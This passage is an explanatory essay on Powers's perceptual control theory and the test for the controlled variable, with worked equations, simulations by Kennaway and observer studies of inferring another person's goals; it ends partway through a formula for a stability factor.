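# What the test for the controlled variable can reveal about another agent's goals and perception

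## How an agent controls what it perceives

The test for the controlled variable is a procedure for working out what an agent is trying to achieve. William T. Powers, a physicist and control engineer, devised it as part of perceptual control theory, his account of how organisms use behaviour to keep their perceptions near preferred values. The *tester* pushes on something in the surroundings of the agent (the *subject*) and watches whether the subject cancels the push.

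A passenger watching a driver hold a car in its lane on a windy day might ask what the driver is keeping constant. It could be the distance from the car to the centre line, the distance to the verge, or the place where the painted line seems to meet the edge of the bonnet, because all of these stay constant together on a straight road of even width. It can't be the angle of the steering wheel, which is almost always changing. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, gives the *perceived* distance between the front of the car and the middle line as one of many things a driver controls. The passenger can measure the distance itself but can't directly observe the driver's perception of it.

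### The parts of the loop

Suppose that the driver does control the distance to the centre line. That distance is an *environmental variable*, a fact about the car and the road. The driver's eyes and nervous system turn light from the road into an internal quantity, the *perceptual signal*, which rises and falls with the distance. The rule by which they do so is the *input function*. A perceptual signal need not involve conscious experience. For example, the voltage from a thermostat's temperature sensor is a perceptual signal.

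The driver also has a *reference value*, the value at which the driver acts to keep the signal. The *error* is the reference value minus the signal. It drives the *output*, here the turning of the wheel. Turning the wheel moves the car, which changes the distance and therefore the signal. Gusts, bumps and a soft tyre also move the car. Each is a *disturbance*, an influence other than the subject's own action that would change the variable if nothing opposed it.

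Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback because an error produces output that reduces the error. If the sign were reversed, a drift to the left would make the driver steer further left, and the car would run off the road.

Everything in the loop changes at once, although its parts are described here in order. The wheel starts to move as soon as the signal starts to depart from the reference value, not after a separate step of looking. The driver also does not need to sense the wind. In a 1988 outline of the theory, collected in *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) pointed out that a control system responds only to the gap between its own signal and its reference, whether one gust or a thousand small influences opened that gap.

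### The equations

In the simplest version every quantity is a single number, all in the same units, and the system has had time to settle:

p = q

q = o + d

o = G(r − p)

Here q is the environmental variable, p the perceptual signal, r the reference value, o the effect of the subject's output on q, and d the effect of the disturbance on q. The number G is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly the loop opposes an error. Since p equals q, the third equation becomes o = G(r − q). Putting that into the second gives q = G(r − q) + d, and collecting the terms in q gives

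q = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose the gain G is 99 and the reference value is 10. With no disturbance, q = 990/100 = 9.9. If the disturbance rises to 20, q rises by only 0.2, to 1010/100 = 10.1, because the subject's output changes from +9.9 to −9.9 to oppose the disturbance. If the output had stayed at +9.9, q would have risen to 29.9. In general, a disturbance has 1/(1 + G) of the effect it would have if the output were fixed.

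The same sum with weaker loops, keeping the reference value at 10:

| Loop gain G | q when d = 0 | q when d = 20 | Output when d = 0 | Output when d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 | −9 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.9 | −9.9 |

At a gain of zero there is no control, and the variable follows the disturbance. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 makes control about ten times tighter but barely changes the output. Powers noted in his 1988 outline that doubling the sensitivity to error roughly halves the error, while the action stays almost the same.

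Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, worked out a more general form of these equations, in which the functions need not be straight lines, and had people do a series of tasks with a control stick and a screen. From their data, he estimated a typical minimum loop gain of 30 (he writes it as −30, counting the reversal of sign as part of the gain). Treating his subjects as perfect controllers therefore introduces an error of about 3%.

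If the loop worked in turns, a gain of 99 would make the output swing more and more widely. Start with q at 0 and no disturbance. The error is 10, the output jumps to 990, the next error is −980, and the output after that is −97,020. Powers showed that this happens because the output moves all the way to its newly computed value at each step. Real muscles and cars take time to move. If the output covers only a fraction of that distance at each step, the loop can settle, and the best fraction is 1/(1 + G), where G is the gain. With a gain of 99, that fraction is one hundredth, and the first step takes q exactly to its resting value of 9.9. At twice that fraction, the loop oscillates forever. The static equations describe only where a stable loop comes to rest, and they fail for disturbances too fast for the subject to follow.

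### Why the actions vary

Solving the same equations for the output gives o = G(r − d)/(1 + G), which is nearly r − d when the gain is high. For a given goal, the subject's action therefore depends on the disturbance. Suppose a driver wants to keep the same lane position on Monday and Tuesday, and does. The driver holds the wheel a little to the left for most of Monday's journey, when the wind is from the left, and to the right on Tuesday, when the wind is from the right. Someone who recorded only the steering would have trouble seeing that the driver had the same goal on both days.

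Powers said that organisms control their perceptions and not their actions. "Control systems do not control their actions: they vary them," he wrote, adding that a driver who controlled the steering wheel instead of the car's position would be in the ditch at once. Marken recounts in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that William James had seen this pattern in 1890. James compared iron filings moving toward a magnet with Romeo moving toward Juliet. A card in the way stops the filings, but Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet. James lacked a mechanism by which a goal could shape present action without the future causing the past. The control loop supplies one, because the reference value is in the subject the whole time.

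A rat pressing a lever for food gives a numerical example of the same thing. Suppose that the rat acts to keep its food at 2 pellets a minute, and that the apparatus delivers one pellet for every 10 presses. The rat will press 20 times a minute. If each pellet requires 20 presses, it will press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter then adds one free pellet a minute, pressing falls back to 20, and with two free pellets a minute it stops. Powers derived this pattern, though not these figures, by assuming near-perfect control. He held that it agreed with existing experimental results, except on extreme schedules where the effort of pressing itself becomes a disturbance. Nothing about the rat has changed, so a plot of its pressing rate against the number of presses required per pellet would mostly describe the apparatus. Powers called this the behavioural illusion, and it is a large part of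 his case that psychologists should look for controlled variables before they look for causes of actions.

In a task that Powers reported in 1979, a participant used a handle to keep a cursor on a fixed target while a computer moved the cursor with an invisible disturbance. According to Marken, the handle movements correlated at about −0.99 with the disturbance and at close to zero with the cursor, although the cursor was the only thing on the screen that could have guided the participant's movements. Marken then ran the same disturbance twice and found that the handle movements were nearly identical on both runs even though the cursor movements were not.

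The static equations alone don't predict that near-zero correlation. In them the output is exactly G times the error, so the two would correlate perfectly. In the simple simulations that reproduce human tracking closely, the error sets the speed of the hand rather than its position, so the two no longer correlate closely, and a person's own unsteadiness reduces the correlation further. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each movement of the cursor triggers a matching movement of the hand.

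### Where the theory came from

Telephone and control engineers worked out the mathematics of negative feedback before the Second World War, and in the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, including Norbert Wiener, proposed that animals use it too. Powers had learned to repair control systems during the war. He began applying the idea to human behaviour in 1953 with the physicist R.K. Clark, and the clinical psychologist R.L. McFarland soon joined them. Their two-part 1960 paper, *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, already describes the whole loop: an internal signal, a reference signal, a device that subtracts one from the other, and an output driven by the error. In 1973 Powers published the full theory as a book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

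Powers disagreed with earlier cybernetics mainly about where the reference value is set. Engineers draw it as an arrow coming in from outside, because somebody sets the dial on a thermostat. Powers argued that psychologists who borrowed the diagram mistook that arrow for a stimulus, whereas an organism sets its own reference value internally. He gives the example of a helmsman who keeps the compass several degrees east of the intended course to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. An onlooker who assumed that the needle belonged on the course line would record a steady error where the helmsman had none. A tester therefore has to infer a subject's reference value from the state that the subject defends.

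Perceptual control theory remains a minority approach in psychology. In the preface to the second edition of *The Control of Perception*, Powers (2005) observed that citations of the book still appeared only sporadically. Marken wrote in 2009 that psychologists had largely ignored the theory because it requires them to give up their usual experimental method of varying a stimulus and measuring a response. More recently, he wrote on the Cambridge Blog that research into purpose was "in its infancy".

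Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, are more hopeful. They list applications from catching fly balls to psychotherapy, and say that supporters have largely answered the objections of critics such as Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke. Apart from these critics, all of these writers advocate the theory, and neither their enthusiasm nor the theory's neglect shows whether it is right. The mathematics of the loop is ordinary engineering, but how much of behaviour fits it is contested.

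### The variable outside and the signal inside

Setting p equal to q was convenient, but it hides the distinction that matters most for the test. The perceptual signal is inside the subject, and the *controlled variable* is the property of the environment that corresponds to it. The input function determines which property that is. Marken describes the controlled variable as typically a function of several physical variables, as Romeo's distance from Juliet depends on where each of them is standing.

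When the perceptual signal p differs from the external variable q, the loop controls p. If the subject's senses read 10% low, so that p = 0.9q, and the gain stays at 99 and the reference value at 10, then with no disturbance q settles at about 11.0 and p at about 9.9. With a disturbance of 20, q settles at about 11.2 and p at about 10.1. The subject holds its perception near 10 as well as before. The variable itself is just as steady, but a tester with an accurate ruler would measure it at about 11.

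Getting the scale wrong does little harm, because the tester has still found the right variable. Getting the input function wrong is more serious. For example, one driver's signal might follow the distance to the centre line, while another's follows the difference between that distance and the distance to the verge. On a road of constant width, both drivers keep the car on the same path and correct for the same gusts. Where the road widens, the first driver stays close to the line and the second moves outward to stay in the middle of the lane. A passenger who had considered only the centre line and never saw the road widen would conclude that both drivers had the same goal.

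The passenger has to think of the variable before testing for it, and can do so only with their own senses, instruments and concepts. Powers acknowledged this in the 1988 outline, where he wrote that because the loop passes through the outside world, "external observers organized in the same way" can discover what another organism controls, provided they learn to apply the same stages of perceptual computation as the organism, or equivalent ones.

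That proviso leaves two interpretations of a passed test. The first is that the test finds what the subject controls, because a subject that cancels every push on a variable must be sensing that variable or something that varies with it. The second is that the test finds what the subject *would* control if it perceived the world as the tester does. For a driver and a passenger, the two interpretations will usually identify the same variable, or nearly the same one. They are less likely to match when the subject is a fish that senses electric fields and the tester is a person with a video camera.

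## How the test for the controlled variable works

In *The Nature of Robots*, published in the home-computing magazine *BYTE* in September, Powers (1979) described nine steps for finding out what another person is controlling. He called the procedure "the nearest approach I know of to mind reading."

### The nine steps

Suppose a tester visits a house in winter and suspects that something is controlling a room's air temperature. Air temperature is then the *candidate variable*, the variable the tester suspects is being controlled. The table applies Powers's steps to this room, using invented figures.

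| Step | What the tester does | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines a variable | Air temperature |
| 2 | Disturbs it by various amounts and in various directions | Opens a window; on another day, brings in an electric heater |
| 3 | Predicts the effect, assuming that no control system is acting | If the radiator stays as hot as it is now, the open window should cool the room by 8°C |
| 4 | Measures the actual effect | The room cools by 0.5°C |
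| 5 | Stops if the actual effect is about as large as the predicted one | It is much smaller, so the tester carries on |
| 6 | Looks for the cause of the opposition and checks that it varies systematically | The radiator gets hotter when the window is open and cooler when the heater is on |
| 7 | Looks for a means of sensing the variable, and stops if there is none | There is a small sensor on the wall |
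| 8 | Blocks the sensor and disturbs the variable again; if control survives, this was the wrong sensor | With the sensor sealed in insulation, the open window cools the room by nearly 8°C |
| 9 | Concludes that the variable is controlled, and takes the state it stays in as the reference value | About 20°C |

Steps 1 to 6 use only disturbances and responses, so the tester doesn't need to know where the control system is, or whether there is one. In steps 7 and 8, the tester has to find out how the subject senses the variable and then interrupt that sensing. Powers treated both steps as required. A tester who finds no sensor has to stop there, without having proved that a control system exists.

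His reason was that the tester chooses the candidate variable with "human prejudices", and the variable that seems obvious may only be related to the one the system senses. (In his own illustration, a statue that rights itself when pushed, the first sensor that the tester covers turns out to work the floodlights.)

The first half of the test depends on step 3, which is easy to overlook. The evidence for control is the ratio of the actual effect to the predicted effect. In the static equations of the loop, this ratio is 1/(1 + G), where G is the loop gain. In the room the ratio is 0.5/8, or one sixteenth, so the loop gain is about 15. If the tester has misjudged how much an open window cools a room, the estimate of the gain is also wrong. Powers set no numerical threshold and asked only that the actual effect be "markedly smaller" than the predicted one.

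### Three cursors and one handle

Powers wanted readers to try the test on each other. His program displayed three cursors, one above another, each of which could move left or right. The subject held a single control handle, picked one cursor, and tried to keep it still for about a minute. Meanwhile the program pushed each cursor around with its own slow disturbance: a sine wave for the top one, a smoothed random wave for the middle one and a triangular wave for the bottom one. If H is the position of the handle, the positions of the cursors are

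C1 = D1 + H

C2 = D2 − H

C3 = D3 + H

The handle moves all three cursors, and it moves the middle one backwards.

If the subject keeps C3 exactly at the middle of the screen, which is position 0, then 0 = D3 + H and so H = −D3. The handle has to trace a mirror image of the disturbance. (A subject who controls the middle cursor has to make H equal to D2, since −H is the handle's effect on that cursor.) Here are three moments from an imaginary run in which the subject controls C3 perfectly:

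| Moment | D1 | D2 | D3 | H | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 | 4 | −4 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −6 | 6 | 6 | −16 | 0 |

If the handle had stayed at rest in the centre, C3 would have moved from 10 to −6. Instead, C3 stays where it is, while the other two cursors move under the combined influence of their own disturbances and the subject's hand.

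Real subjects come close to this. For the tracking task with one cursor, Powers gave typical correlations of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance and about 0.1 between the handle and the controlled cursor. He pointed out that a standard statistical analysis would identify the invisible disturbance as the cause of the behaviour and discard the cursor as irrelevant. If the screen also displayed the size of the disturbance as a number, a bystander would conclude that the number was driving the subject's hand, although the subject could ignore it and do just as well.

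To complete the test, the tester covers the suspected cursor with a strip of cardboard, and control should fail.

A person can control other things on the screen besides the three cursors. The subject might keep C1 level with C2, keep all three in a straight line, or make one cursor swing slowly from side to side. Powers thought the number of possible controlled variables in this simple display was unlimited. But the subject could not keep C1 level with C3, because the handle moves those two together and doesn't change the gap between them.

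A tester who considers only single cursors can therefore misidentify what the subject is controlling. Suppose the subject keeps C1 level with C2. From Powers's equations, this requires H = (D2 − D1)/2, which puts both cursors at (D1 + D2)/2. If the disturbance to C1 then rises by 10, C1 moves by 5, half the predicted effect. A loop with a gain of 1 would produce the same movement, so the tester might report that the subject was weakly controlling C1, when the subject was perfectly controlling the gap between C1 and C2.

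### Why the expected correlations disappear

Many statistical methods for inferring causes from data rely on Faithfulness, roughly the assumption that if one thing affects another, the two will correlate unless several effects happen to cancel exactly. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2013) argued that control systems routinely break this assumption because they work by cancelling effects.

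His simplest simulation has a controller whose output changes at a speed proportional to its error:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the perceptual signal (here equal to the variable outside), R the reference value, O the output, D the disturbance, and k a constant that sets how quickly the controller reacts. Kennaway fixed R at 0 and k at 100, made D drift smoothly and randomly over a second or so, and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds. The disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the error did. These were the correlations:

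| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and perception | Yes | 0.043 |
| Perception and output | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through perception | −0.999 |

In runs of this length, Kennaway could not distinguish a correlation below about 0.05 from zero. The strong correlation therefore appears where there is no direct link, while both direct links show no detectable correlation.

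The correlation of −0.999 arises because the output again mirrors the disturbance, with O nearly equal to −D. The lack of correlation between perception and output follows from the first equation. With R at 0, it becomes dO/dt = −kP, so the perception is proportional to the rate at which the output changes. Over any stretch of time in which the output finishes where it started, the integral of O × dO/dt is zero, because it equals half the difference between the final and initial values of O². The times when the output is high and rising balance the times when it is high and falling, so the correlation is zero. Since D is nearly −O, the perception hardly correlates with the disturbance either.

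This proof applies only when the error sets how fast the output changes. When the error sets the output directly, the two still correlate perfectly, but an observer would have trouble using that correlation because good control makes the error very small. In a further simulation, Kennaway added a second disturbance that the observer could not measure and that contributed a tenth of the total variance. The observer could still measure the output and the main disturbance. Their sum would have equalled the perception exactly without the second disturbance, but now correlated with it at only 0.13.

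An onlooker who sees a hand mirror a disturbance this closely may well conclude that the subject is predicting it. Kennaway discusses a similar mistake, the idea that a control system senses the disturbance and calculates the output needed to offset it. By his figures, a controller that perfectly cancelled the main disturbance but left the unmeasured one unopposed would give the variable a standard deviation of 0.318. The simulated controller sensed neither disturbance and kept the standard deviation to 0.046, about seven times smaller.

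He gives the example of a candle placed next to a room thermostat. The furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles. There isn't one, since the thermostat senses only its own temperature. (A tester who had chosen the temperature of the whole room as the candidate variable would learn from the candle that this was not quite the right variable.)

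Some controllers make predictions. Kennaway accepts that a model of the environment or a sensor for the disturbance can improve performance, but holds that no system can control a variable without sensing it. A close match between action and disturbance is weak evidence of prediction, because a subject that doesn't predict can produce the same match.

If a push should move a variable by a clear physical route, but the variable doesn't move, something may be controlling it. The test uses this missing correlation between the push and the variable as evidence.

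### How the first six steps can mislead

A variable may also stay still when pushed because something is physically holding it in place. A nail holds a board in place against all sorts of pushes, but it has no goal. In Powers's example, the tester pushes something that should tilt, then finds an iron rod propping it up from behind. Powers blamed the tester's prediction, because the tester did not know enough to say what the push would do.

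Springs are harder to rule out. Suppose the tester knows of one spring attached to an object and calculates that a push will move the object 10 cm. A second, hidden spring, nine times as stiff, is also attached, so the object moves only 1 cm. The ratio of actual to predicted effect is one tenth, which suggests a loop gain of 9. The force opposing the push also varies systematically with the push, as step 6 requires. The springs pass the first six steps but fail step 7 because they don't sense anything.

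Kennaway makes a similar comparison with a ball in a bowl. He separates such passive systems from control systems by asking whether the system draws on a source of energy to oppose the disturbance. The ball also stays displaced for as long as someone pushes it, whereas a variable controlled by his first simulated controller gives way slightly and then returns to its old value while the push continues. Such a return suggests control, but lasting displacement doesn't rule it out, because a controller whose output is proportional to its error also leaves some displacement.

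The first six steps can also miss existing control. A loop with a gain of 0.1 lets through 91% of the effect of a disturbance, and a tester with ordinary measurement error would stop at step 5. The test can also miss strong control if the disturbances are too fast. When Kennaway made his disturbances vary ten times as fast as his controllers could settle, the pattern of correlations changed completely, and in two of the examples the output no longer correlated with any other variable. A disturbance can also be too powerful for the subject to oppose. Powers complained that to manipulate a variable that an animal controls, experimenters have to strap the animal down, and then they can't observe it controlling anything. A failed test therefore rules out only control that was strong and quick enough to resist the disturbances used.

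Finally, the subject may change its mind about what value the variable should have. The variable then moves even though it is under control, and a tester looking for a constant would reject it. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the reference value varied as widely as the disturbance did. The perception followed the reference value, with a correlation of 0.998, and still had no detectable correlation with the disturbance. The output's correlation with the disturbance weakened from −0.999 to −0.718. With a subject like this, a tester should check whether the disturbance had its expected effect, not whether the variable stayed still.

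Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable* describes a computer game that applies the test. Three characters move around a screen, and the player uses a mouse to make one of them dodge or eat a stream of doughnuts. The mouse moves all three characters at once, and the program adds a different disturbance to each. According to Marken, nobody can tell by looking which character the player is moving on purpose. The program identifies that character by calculating the correlation between each character's movements and the disturbance to it, then choosing the character with the lowest correlation. If the player's intended path and the three disturbances are independent and vary by the same amount, the correlation should be about zero for the controlled character and 0.58 for each of the others.

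### Watching without disturbing

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) studied how badly people do when they can only watch, using a demonstration that Powers had devised. Two people stand at a whiteboard with a pair of rubber bands knotted together in the middle, and each holds a pen through one end. The volunteer, on the left, is told to keep the knot over a dot on the board. The demonstrator, on the right, moves their pen around, which disturbs the knot, and the volunteer has to make roughly equal and opposite movements to keep it in place. The volunteer's pen leaves a drawing that looks a little like a boxing kangaroo.

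Participants watched a 32-second video of this and said what they thought the volunteer had been told to do. They did not get to move anything themselves. Willett and colleagues varied what they told the viewers beforehand:

| Viewers | What they heard beforehand | Number | Correct answers | Share who missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to university open days | There is a rubber band between the pens | 102 | 0 | 100% |
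| Online, new to the demonstration | The rubber band has a knot in the middle | 203 | 26 | 87% |
| Open-day visitors, "knot" group | Watch the knot as closely as possible | 40 | 5 | 88% |
| Open-day visitors, "pen" group | Watch the volunteer's pen as closely as possible | 39 | 4 | 90% |

(For the first study, the paper gives the number of participants as 102 in one place and 104 in another.)

Many viewers thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as a horse or a map of Crete. Others thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. When they later heard the right answer and watched the video again, most viewers in the first two studies found the answer highly believable.

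Willett and colleagues' conclusion that inattention is probably not the cause seems too strong. They base it on the finding that telling people to watch the knot made no difference, but those people still divided their attention between the knot and the pen. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time), they rated their time looking at the knot at 4.8 on average and their time looking at the pen at 4.3. With about 40 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from watching the knot.

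Counting "do the opposite of the person on the right" as a mistake like the map of Crete is also a little harsh. If the two bands are equally stretchy, a volunteer who mirrors the demonstrator's pen around the dot will keep the knot over the dot. Willett and colleagues respond with a computer model that controls the knot's position without any information about the demonstrator's pen. The model's pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98, so someone who cares only about the knot could have produced the drawing. That doesn't show that someone mirroring the demonstrator would have drawn anything different. Willett and colleagues knew the goal because the volunteer had been instructed to pursue it.

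A tester without that knowledge could find out by holding the demonstrator's pen still and pulling the knot sideways with a finger. A volunteer mirroring the pen would do nothing, while one controlling the knot would pull it back.

A badly chosen disturbance can make a by-product pass the first six steps. Suppose the tester holds the demonstrator's pen still and nudges the volunteer's pen instead. The nudge moves the knot, so the volunteer brings the pen back to where it was. The pen resists pushes in every direction, so the tester might well decide that the volunteer is controlling its position. The mistake becomes obvious as soon as the demonstrator's pen moves, because the volunteer's pen moves too. In Powers's second step, the tester applies disturbances of various sizes and directions. This case suggests that the disturbances should also reach the candidate variable by more than one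 route.

Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019), in *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*, made the by-product much easier to mistake for the goal. They tested 164 people in pairs, randomly assigning one person in each pair to act and the other to observe. The actor used a mouse to keep a dot inside a circle. The disturbance to the dot was an inverted, handwritten "hello", so the mouse movements that cancelled it wrote "hello" the right way up, and the screen displayed the trace. Most observers thought the actor had been told to write "hello". The actors reported that they had been keeping the dot in the circle and had not noticed writing anything.

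In the University of Manchester's *Theories underpinning psychological practice ‘wrong’*, Mansell described "an almost 100% contradiction between the actors' and observers' answers". This figure compares the two groups' answers and doesn't give the exact share of observers who missed the goal.

The observers' guess was reasonable, because random mouse movements almost never spell a word and the observers could not have known that the experimenters had hidden one in the disturbance. The study shows that a person's actions can carry a clear pattern that the person neither intends nor notices. It is weaker evidence of how often people misread each other in ordinary life, where the by-products of actions rarely look like handwriting. The rubber-band drawings were less contrived, but Willett and colleagues acknowledge that those results might be specific to the demonstration. They cite two earlier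 tracking studies in which most participants also chose the wrong intention, even from a list.

A tester could change the disturbance to find out quickly whether the actor is trying to write "hello" or to keep the dot in the circle. If the actor is writing, the word should remain as far as the actor can preserve it. If the actor is controlling the dot, the trace will turn into something else and the dot will stay in the circle.

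Even with the right candidate variable, the tester's measurements may not match the subject's perception. Willett and colleagues first gave their model a reference value of zero, so it acted to keep the knot exactly over the dot as measured from the video. Its predictions of the volunteer's pen movements had a typical error of 7% of the movements' range. When they let the reference value vary, the error fell to 3%, and the best-fitting reference position for the knot was 32 pixels to the left of the dot and 10 pixels away from it vertically. They attribute this offset to parallax. The volunteer was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when the camera recorded it as off to one side.

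## What it means for two agents' perception to match

Willett and colleagues chose the right variable in the rubber-band demonstration, but they apparently measured it from a different zero point than the volunteer did. A tester's perception can therefore match a subject's in one respect and differ in another. The table lists five things they might share.

| What the tester and the subject share | What sharing it means | Could a difference change the subject's actions? |
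|---|---|---|
| Sensors | They pick up the world through the same kinds of organ or instrument | Yes, if a disturbance affects one kind of sensor more than the other |
| Input function | They combine what they sense by the same rule | Yes, if a disturbance changes the result of one rule more than the result of the other |
| Internal scale | The same state of the world gives a signal of the same size | No, if the reference value and the output function differ to match |
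| Levels and categories | They build complex perceptions out of the same simpler ones, and draw the same boundaries between kinds of thing | Sometimes, but some differences in organisation leave no trace |
| Conscious experience | Perceiving the world feels the same to both | Not unless something else differs too |

### Sensors and input functions

Suppose two people each adjust the heating to keep a room comfortable, one going by a wall thermometer and the other by how warm her skin feels. If someone opens a window in winter, both turn the heating up. If someone turns on a fan, only the second person does, because moving air cools warm skin but not a dry thermometer. A tester who tried only the window would find no difference between them.

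People with normal colour vision also have slightly different sensors. Alex Byrne's *Inverted Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a 1968 experiment by Hurvich and colleagues on the wavelength at which light looks green with no trace of blue or yellow. Among 50 people, it ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. That is a large range, since a shift of 15 nanometres either way makes this pure green look distinctly bluish or yellowish. Byrne attributes such variation to differences in the eye's lens and light-sensitive pigments, among other factors. If two of these people each adjusted a lamp to keep it pure green, they might hold it at different wavelengths. From those wavelengths alone, a tester couldn't tell whether their eyes differed or they wanted different greens.

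Two people with identical eyes could still control different things. In 1978, Powers reported a version of the cursor task with four cursors. He asked people to hold something constant other than the position of a single cursor, without telling them what. Most were baffled at first, and some remained so until he gave them broad hints. Powers counted 16 things a person could hold constant, including the positions of the single cursors, but the handle allowed control of only one at a time.

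Light from all four cursors reached the subject's eyes throughout, so these possibilities differ in the input function, not the sensors. The tester can distinguish them by pushing cursor 2, because a subject who is controlling cursor 2 will move the handle, while one who is keeping cursors 1 and 4 level will not.

### Why the internal scale does not show

Suppose that the subject's input function multiplies the environmental variable q by a constant, k_i, and that the output function multiplies the error by another constant, k_o. (Marken makes the same simplification in his textbook.) Then

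p = k_i q

o = k_o(r − p)

Substituting the first equation into the second and taking k_i outside the bracket gives

o = k_o(r − k_i q) = k_o k_i(r/k_i − q)

The subject's action therefore depends on q and on only two properties of the subject. One is the product k_o k_i, which is the loop gain when the output adds directly to q. The other is the ratio r/k_i, the value of q at which the error is zero. Two subjects with the same product and the same ratio will act identically under every disturbance, even if their internal signals are quite different. Here are two such subjects, with the figures for subject A taken from the loop with a gain of 99 in the first section:

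| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Input constant k_i | 1 | 2 |
| Output constant k_o | 99 | 49.5 |
| Reference value r | 10 | 20 |
| Product k_o k_i | 99 | 99 |
| Ratio r/k_i | 10 | 10 |
| With no disturbance: q | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| With no disturbance: signal p | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| With no disturbance: output o | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| With a disturbance of 20: q | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| With a disturbance of 20: signal p | 10.1 | 20.2 |
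| With a disturbance of 20: output o | −9.9 | −9.9 |

A tester who reports that both subjects have a reference value of 10 is right about q, the external variable, but can't tell from the test whether the internal signal is 10, 20 or some number of nerve impulses per second. The two people with the green lamps pose the same problem, because a difference in r/k_i could come from r or from k_i.

The result also holds for functions whose graphs aren't straight lines. Let p = f(q), where f is any input function, and let the output be o = g(r − p), where g is any function of the error. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger number always gives a larger result, such as the logarithm of a positive number. Because φ never gives two different numbers the same result, it has an inverse function φ⁻¹ that undoes it.

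Imagine another subject whose signal is P = φ(p), whose reference value is R = φ(r), and whose output is

o = g(φ⁻¹(R) − φ⁻¹(P))

Undoing the rescaling inside the bracket gives g(r − p), the original subject's output. The two subjects respond to the same q with the same action, so their actions have the same effect on q, and they continue to act identically whatever the tester does. This also holds if g sets the speed of the hand rather than its position. The two accounts are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same actions under every disturbance.

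The signal could even fall as the variable it represents rises. If k_i is −1, k_o is −99 and r is −10, the product k_i·k_o is still 99 and the ratio r/k_i is still 10. A driver whose internal signal falls as the car moves away from the line can steer just as well as one whose signal rises.

This argument allows the output function to change along with the scale. If the tester knows the output function, or has good reason to think it stays the same, some rescalings become detectable. For example, suppose subject A's k_i and r double but k_o stays at 99. The ratio of r to k_i is still 10, but the product of k_i and k_o is now 198, so a disturbance of 20 moves q by about 0.1 instead of 0.2.

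If a subject perceived q on a logarithmic scale and its output function stayed the same, it would resist disturbances less effectively at higher values of q. Suppose that p = ln q and o = k(r − ln q), with k fixed at 1,600. A small change in q changes ln q by that amount divided by q, so the loop gain is k/q. The gain is 100 when the subject holds q near 16 and 25 when it holds q near 64. A disturbance of 1 therefore moves q by about 0.01 near 16 and about 0.04 near 64. If the signal were q itself and k were 100, the disturbance would move q by about 0.01 at both values. But the same would happen with the logarithmic signal if the subject's output function became four times as strong at the higher value, so these measurements would not reveal the logarithm.

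Good control makes output functions hard to identify. Powers reprogrammed his tracking task so that the handle had less effect near the centre of the screen than near the edges. People still kept the cursor within about 2% of the full range, and most noticed nothing different. Their handle movements followed the curve he calculated from the equipment alone. In a more extreme version, the handle worked backwards near the centre, and people skipped quickly across that region. Powers's computer simulations did the same, whether he made the simulated subject linear or non-linear. Only the small remaining errors carry information about the output function, and these are mixed with the person's natural unsteadiness.

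### Area or perimeter

Unlike a change of scale, a different input function can change which variable is controlled. In MindReadings' *Control of Size*, a demonstration on Marken's website, the height of a rectangle keeps changing, and the participant moves a mouse to adjust its width so that the rectangle stays the same size as a filled circle for one minute. "Size" could mean area or perimeter, so a tester and a subject can agree that the subject is controlling the rectangle's size when one means area and the other means perimeter.

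Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, calls the height d, because it is the disturbance, and the width o, because it is the subject's output. The area is d × o and the perimeter is 2(d + o). Suppose the rectangle starts as a 4 by 4 square. Its area and its perimeter are then both 16, each in its own units. These are the widths that would keep each of them at 16:

| Height d | Width that keeps the area at 16 | Width that keeps the perimeter at 16 | Difference |
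|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.333 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 3.902 | 3.9 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.667 | 2 | 0.667 |

Keeping the area constant and keeping the perimeter constant require very different widths at a height of 2, but nearly the same width at 4.1. The difference is exactly (d − 4)²/d, where d is the height, so halving a small disturbance from a height of 4 makes the difference about four times smaller. On a graph of width against height, the widths for constant area form a curve, and the widths for constant perimeter form a straight line that touches the curve at the square.

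People's hand movements are too imprecise to reveal a difference of 0.002. If the widths covered a range of 8 units and the participant's typical error was 2% of that range, as in Powers's tracking task, the error would be 0.16, more than 60 times too large to detect the difference. A tester who disturbs the height only slightly, perhaps to avoid disrupting the subject's control, therefore learns almost nothing about which variable the subject is controlling.

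The same gentle disturbance would identify some other goals at once. In *Control of Perception*, Marken has people control the angle, the shape or the area of a rectangle. If the subject in the height-and-width task wanted to keep the rectangle square, they would widen it to 4.1 to match a height of 4.1, whereas someone controlling area or perimeter would narrow it.

The demonstration scores each candidate variable with a *stability factor*:

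S = 1 − V_obs/V_exp

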